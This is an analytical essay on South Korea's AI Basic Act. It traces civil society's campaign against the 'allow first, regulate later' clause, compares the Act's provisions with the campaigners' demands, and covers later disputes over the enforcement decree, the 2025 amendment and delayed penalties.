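The Science Ministry removed the allow-first clause from the bill before the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this happened. Jang Yeo-kyung (credited as Yeo-kyung Chang) and Oh co-wrote it, so it is the campaigners' own version of events.

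### The deletion

Citing the minutes, Chang and colleagues write that the science committee's bill-review subcommittee passed the merged text on 14 February 2023 without much debate on the main issues. Civil society groups then asked the full committee not to take it up.

The groups also sent the committee an opinion paper. The Science Ministry responded to it on 26 April 2023, and the groups submitted a rebuttal. The campaigners believed the ministry effectively controlled the bill's content.

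On 21 August the Human Rights Commission wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly. It recommended that legislators remove the clause and add provisions, including human rights impact assessments, to prevent and regulate discrimination and human rights violations.

The ministry later told the civil society side that it had revised the bill to reflect civil society's opinions. According to Chang and colleagues, it had removed the clause but had not acted on the demand for stronger duties on companies. They give no date for the revision, but describe it after the EU's agreement on its AI Act in December 2023 and before the Seoul AI summit of May 2024.

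No committee seems to have adopted the revised text. When the bill lapsed, Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail* still described it as allowing technology first and regulating afterwards. The article was probably describing the December 2022 bill, which remained formally pending while the ministry worked on a newer draft. The four groups' statement that the previous Assembly had deleted the clause is a little too strong, because the ministry had dropped it from a draft that never reached a vote.

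### Why the ministry gave way

The four groups credited their own objections for the ministry's decision to drop the clause. The ministry gave much the same reason in public, and in closed meetings with companies it reportedly said that it had "minimally incorporated civil society's opposing views." The campaigners are the source for both remarks, but they had little reason to invent the second, which makes their success look small. The second remark also helps explain the ministry's choice. If the clause was only declaratory, as Sangchul Park argues, the ministry could drop it without adding to any company's obligations.

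Asia Business Daily reported mainly the industry's regrets, but it also noted that civic groups had strongly opposed the principle. The paper expected the same controversy in the next Assembly.

The Human Rights Commission may have added to the pressure. Chang and colleagues complain that the Assembly "completely ignored" its opinion, but the clause was removed, as the commission had asked. The complaint does fit the rest of the opinion, because the revision contained no mandatory impact assessments. Since the commission and the groups both wanted the clause deleted, there is no good way to tell how much each contributed.

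Alarm over generative AI is a third possible cause. *인공지능의 FATE*, a July 2023 briefing in the Assembly research service's series 이슈와 논점, described growing calls to control AI after ChatGPT's release. It cited a public database in which reported AI incidents and controversies rose from 10 in 2012 to 260 in 2021. Shin & Kim also linked the Korean debate on regulating high-risk AI to ChatGPT.

The timing counts against public alarm about generative AI as the main explanation. ChatGPT was already available when members filed the December 2022 bill and when the subcommittee approved the merged text. Public worry grew over the following months and may have made the clause harder to defend. But a ministry responding to new dangers would have had reason to add duties, and the campaigners report that it added none. The alarm had a clearer effect on the 2024 bills, most of which required companies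 to label generative AI output.

The groups' explanation is therefore the best supported of the three, although it rests largely on their own testimony. It also accounts for how little they won. The Heinrich Böll Foundation observed in 2026 that the digital justice movement had not yet become a broad social movement, so the ministry had limited reason to offer more.

The ministry's position on penalties had not changed either. In May 2024 it said the bill contained none because "excessive regulation may stifle the development of the industry." Minbyun's digital committee quoted this in a joint comment it released before the Seoul summit, which was also signed by PSPD and four other organisations. They asked how the government meant to prevent abuses of AI, such as deepfakes, without obligatory safeguards. The government had not invited groups critical of its AI policy to the summit.

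### The lapse and the clause's return

The ministry pressed for the bill's passage before the summit, but the Assembly held its last plenary on 28 May 2024 without voting on it. The bill lapsed when the term ended the next day. Only one of its seven original sponsors, Min Hyung-bae, won a seat in the new Assembly.

Companies regretted the loss. One industry insider's reason, given to Asia Business Daily, was that companies would face a "survival crossroads" if regulation came later and forced services to shut down. This is close to the campaigners' argument that firms are better off knowing in advance what the law prohibits. It also suggests that some companies valued the bill more for its certainty than for its promise of late regulation.

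New bills followed as soon as the next Assembly opened. Jeong Jeom-sig filed the most important one, which every member of the governing People Power Party signed. It left out the allow-first clause, as the ministry had promised, but otherwise differed little from the merged text of 2023, according to Chang and colleagues.

Two other Assembly members brought the clause back. Kim Sung-won of the governing party included it as Article 11 of one bill, and Kim Woo-young of the opposition included it as Article 14 of another. In their October 2024 opinion, the four groups said they actively opposed its return.

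The two bills were otherwise quite different. The groups listed eight bills that imposed trust measures on high-risk-area AI, including Kim Woo-young's but not Kim Sung-won's. They also praised Kim Woo-young's bill as the only one that clearly distinguished the provider of an AI system from the organisation that operates it. Evidently, a legislator could favour the allow-first principle and still want fairly precise duties.

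Both bills were among the 19 merged to produce the AI Basic Act, as Shin & Kim's list of the original bills shows. The merged bill did not include the clause.

The groups had asked for a special committee on AI drawing on several of the Assembly's standing committees. Instead, the science committee held one hearing, in September 2024, and its subcommittee met twice on the bills. The groups' own draft law reached the Assembly only as a petition, which Kim Nam-geun of the Democratic Party introduced on 3 December. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law the same day. During the impeachment that followed, the parties passed the AI Basic Act without partisan disagreement, as part of a package of laws for people's livelihoods.

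### The demands and the AI Basic Act

The Assembly amended the Act a year later, and the current text dates from 20 January 2026. None of its article headings, as published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), is about default permission or prohibited AI. The table compares the demands with the Act, using the ministry's article numbers and Chang and colleagues' description of the provisions as first passed.

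| Demand | AI Basic Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No default permission | No such clause | Met |
| Bans on certain uses | No article on prohibited AI | Not met |
| Firm duties for high-risk AI | Companies give advance notice (Article 31) and take measures for safety and reliability (Article 34) | Partly met |
| Human rights impact assessments | Companies must "make efforts" to assess high-impact AI (Article 35) | Partly met |
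| Penalties | The ministry can investigate and order corrections (Article 40); fines (Article 43) | Partly met |
| Rights for affected persons | A definition (Article 2) and a principle that they should receive explanations (Article 3) | Partly met |
| Remedies | Affected persons can file reports and complaints, but the Act sets out no procedure for redress | Largely unmet |
| Coverage of defence and security AI | Exempt (Article 4) | Not met |
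| An independent supervisor | The Science Ministry is in charge | Not met |

Leaving the clause out of the AI law (first row) did not repeal the general statute that its wording came from. Officials who want a statutory basis for regulating late can still look to that statute.

On bans, the government replied that only the European Union had prohibited particular AI systems, and that bans could hold back the industry. The first point does not answer the groups' question about whether Korea wanted to allow such systems.

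The new term "high-impact AI" covers similar fields to the old "high-risk-area AI", but the Assembly added the assessment of pupils in early childhood, primary and secondary education, one of the gaps the groups had pointed out. Chang and colleagues still find it unclear whether the list includes emotion recognition, AI meant to influence elections, or biometric analysis outside criminal investigation and arrest, as in the airport project.

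Under the Act, a company that neglects the safety and reliability measures in Article 34 risks a fine only if it disobeys a ministry order to stop or correct the breach. Before issuing that order, the ministry has to learn of a suspected breach and investigate it. This still goes further than the bills of 2023 and early 2024, and it lets the ministry demand documents that an outsider could not obtain. The new power of investigation drew objections at the legislation committee's meeting on 17 December 2024, Asia Business Daily reported.

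The provisions on affected persons are an improvement on paper. The woman whose benefit application the software rejected would no longer have to count as a "user" to be protected. Article 3 recognises her right to a clear explanation of the main reasons for the result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible, and she can complain to the authorities. Yet Chang and colleagues also criticise the Act for having no provisions on affected persons' rights. This is probably because Article 3 is among the Act's basic principles, while companies' duties are in a later chapter, so it is unclear how she would make the agency answer her. In their summary, the campaigners mention no right for her to refuse the software's decision and no body to mediate the dispute.

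The defence exemption was a new grievance. The Assembly added it at the request of the National Intelligence Service, according to Chang and colleagues, who call it "toxic" and point to the agency's history of political interference. The government and the Assembly said that separate laws should regulate AI for defence and national security. The campaigners would have preferred the AI Basic Act to apply until the Assembly passed those laws.

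The Act also omits a demand about general-purpose AI, meaning models such as the one behind ChatGPT that companies can adapt to many tasks. The four groups wanted developers to publish an outline of their training data, because people cannot object to the misuse of their personal data or copyrighted work if they do not know about it. The Act requires developers of the largest systems to identify and reduce risks (Article 32), but not to disclose their training data.

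The law also includes some of what the groups had specifically opposed. Article 26 provides for an AI promotion association and Article 28 for private ethics committees, the kind of bodies the groups feared would lobby for industry. Article 12, however, provides for the AI safety institute they had supported. Yang Seung-yeop, writing on AI and social security, reached an overall judgement similar to that of the groups. Yang describes the Act as mixing the European approach, which stresses basic rights, with an American one that promotes industry, with somewhat more weight on promotion.

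### The dispute since the law passed

Industry began to complain within a week. On 31 December 2024, the research institute of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, which represents internet companies, published a paper calling the law a promotion law that blocks industry. According to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*, the institute objected mainly to vague rules.

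The association's chairman, Park Seong-ho, made the argument at a science committee hearing in February 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports calls there for a grace period of two to three years. Companies worried about the definition of high-impact AI, the labelling of AI output and the ministry's power to investigate. Park wanted the government to phase in regulation and clearly define its targets in the enforcement decree, the detailed rules that the government issues under a law.

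In April a group of lawmakers proposed suspending some of the duties on companies. According to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025), the Human Rights Commission asked the Assembly to consider the proposal carefully because the duties were needed for transparency, safety and reliability from a system's planning to its operation. The commission was defending a law that had met only part of its 2023 recommendations.

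The ministry published a draft of the decree in September 2025, and both sides disliked it. CCIA (2025), an American trade association for technology companies, called for changes to the rules on transparency, high-impact AI and impact assessments. It also said the term "AI business operator" was too broad, and that the decree should distinguish developers who build a system from companies that put it into their services. The four groups had made almost the same criticism of the bills a year earlier.

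Campaigners' main concern was the decree's scope. The Act let the government add to the ten fields in which AI can count as high-impact, but the draft decree added none and recognised a "significant impact" in only a few specific cases. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* cites surveillance AI as a notable omission and records criticism of the decision to delay penalties. PSPD signed a further joint statement on 29 December 2025, but searches have not found its text.

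Some critics on the industry side also doubted that the duties would do much good. In *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025), a paper for the American think tank ITIF, Kim Se-jin and Hodan Omar praised the Act's support for data, skills and industrial clusters but argued that its labelling and reporting rules would create paperwork without making companies meaningfully accountable. The four groups had also predicted little practical effect, but they wanted more specific duties backed by penalties. Kim and Omar instead wanted the Assembly to revise the regulatory part of the Act because it could weaken the rest.

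The first amendment offered little to either camp. The Assembly combined nine bills into it and passed it on 30 December 2025, before the Act had taken effect. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) describes it as mostly a legal basis for initiatives that the government had already announced. The new articles provide help with the cost of using AI products (Article 17-2) and support for research institutes (Articles 22-2 and 22-3).

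Article 3(5), an addition that could be mistaken for an answer to the civil society groups, protects "AI-vulnerable groups" and guarantees them a say in policy. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains that the term means people who have difficulty using AI products. The ministry's draft of the amended decree included job seekers, women returning from a career break, farmers and employees of small companies outside the capital region. A job seeker could therefore gain better access to AI tools without any new protection from an employer's screening software.

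These parts of the amendment took effect on 21 July 2026, along with a rule that public institutions consider AI products first when making purchases. Companies were still bringing up the criteria for high-impact AI then, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026), an article on the law's first six months.

### Whether delayed penalties restore the old principle

The government has spent the Act's first year issuing guidance and helping companies adjust, with little emphasis on punishment. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reported in October that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, considered this a model for other countries. No fines under the Act have been reported so far.

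Critics have good reason to see the delay as a continuation of "allow first, regulate later". While it lasts, a company can launch a high-impact system without the required safeguards and risk little more than advice from the ministry. The official reasoning has hardly changed either. After the Act passed, Oh wrote for APC that government and industry favoured promoting AI first and regulating it gradually, on the grounds that adoption was still at an early stage. Oh countered that employers already used recruitment AI widely and that the police had reportedly finished testing cameras meant to track people and predict crime.

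The contrary view is that companies' duties apply even while fines are delayed. Since 22 January 2026, companies have had to tell people in advance about high-impact AI and take measures to make it safe. Under the 2023 clause, a company could have pointed to a statute that favoured letting it go ahead. The grace period is also temporary, whereas the clause would have stayed in force until the Assembly repealed it. And if companies do not yet understand their duties, as both CCIA and the four groups had reason to fear, early fines could fall more on confused companies than on careless ones.

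This second answer is right about the law, but it depends on companies complying before anyone can fine them. In the hiring example, an employer that follows the Act would have addressed the risks of its software before it rejected the first applicant. If the employer ignored the Act, the applicant would be in about the same position as under the 2023 bill, with a complaint but no access to the scores.

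The end of the grace period will change less than either side implies. Even when fines are fully available, a company that neglects its duties under Article 34 can wait until the ministry finds the breach and orders it to act, then comply without paying a fine. For those duties, the state still intervenes after the problem appears. This results from how the Assembly wrote the penalties, so a decree on timing cannot change it.
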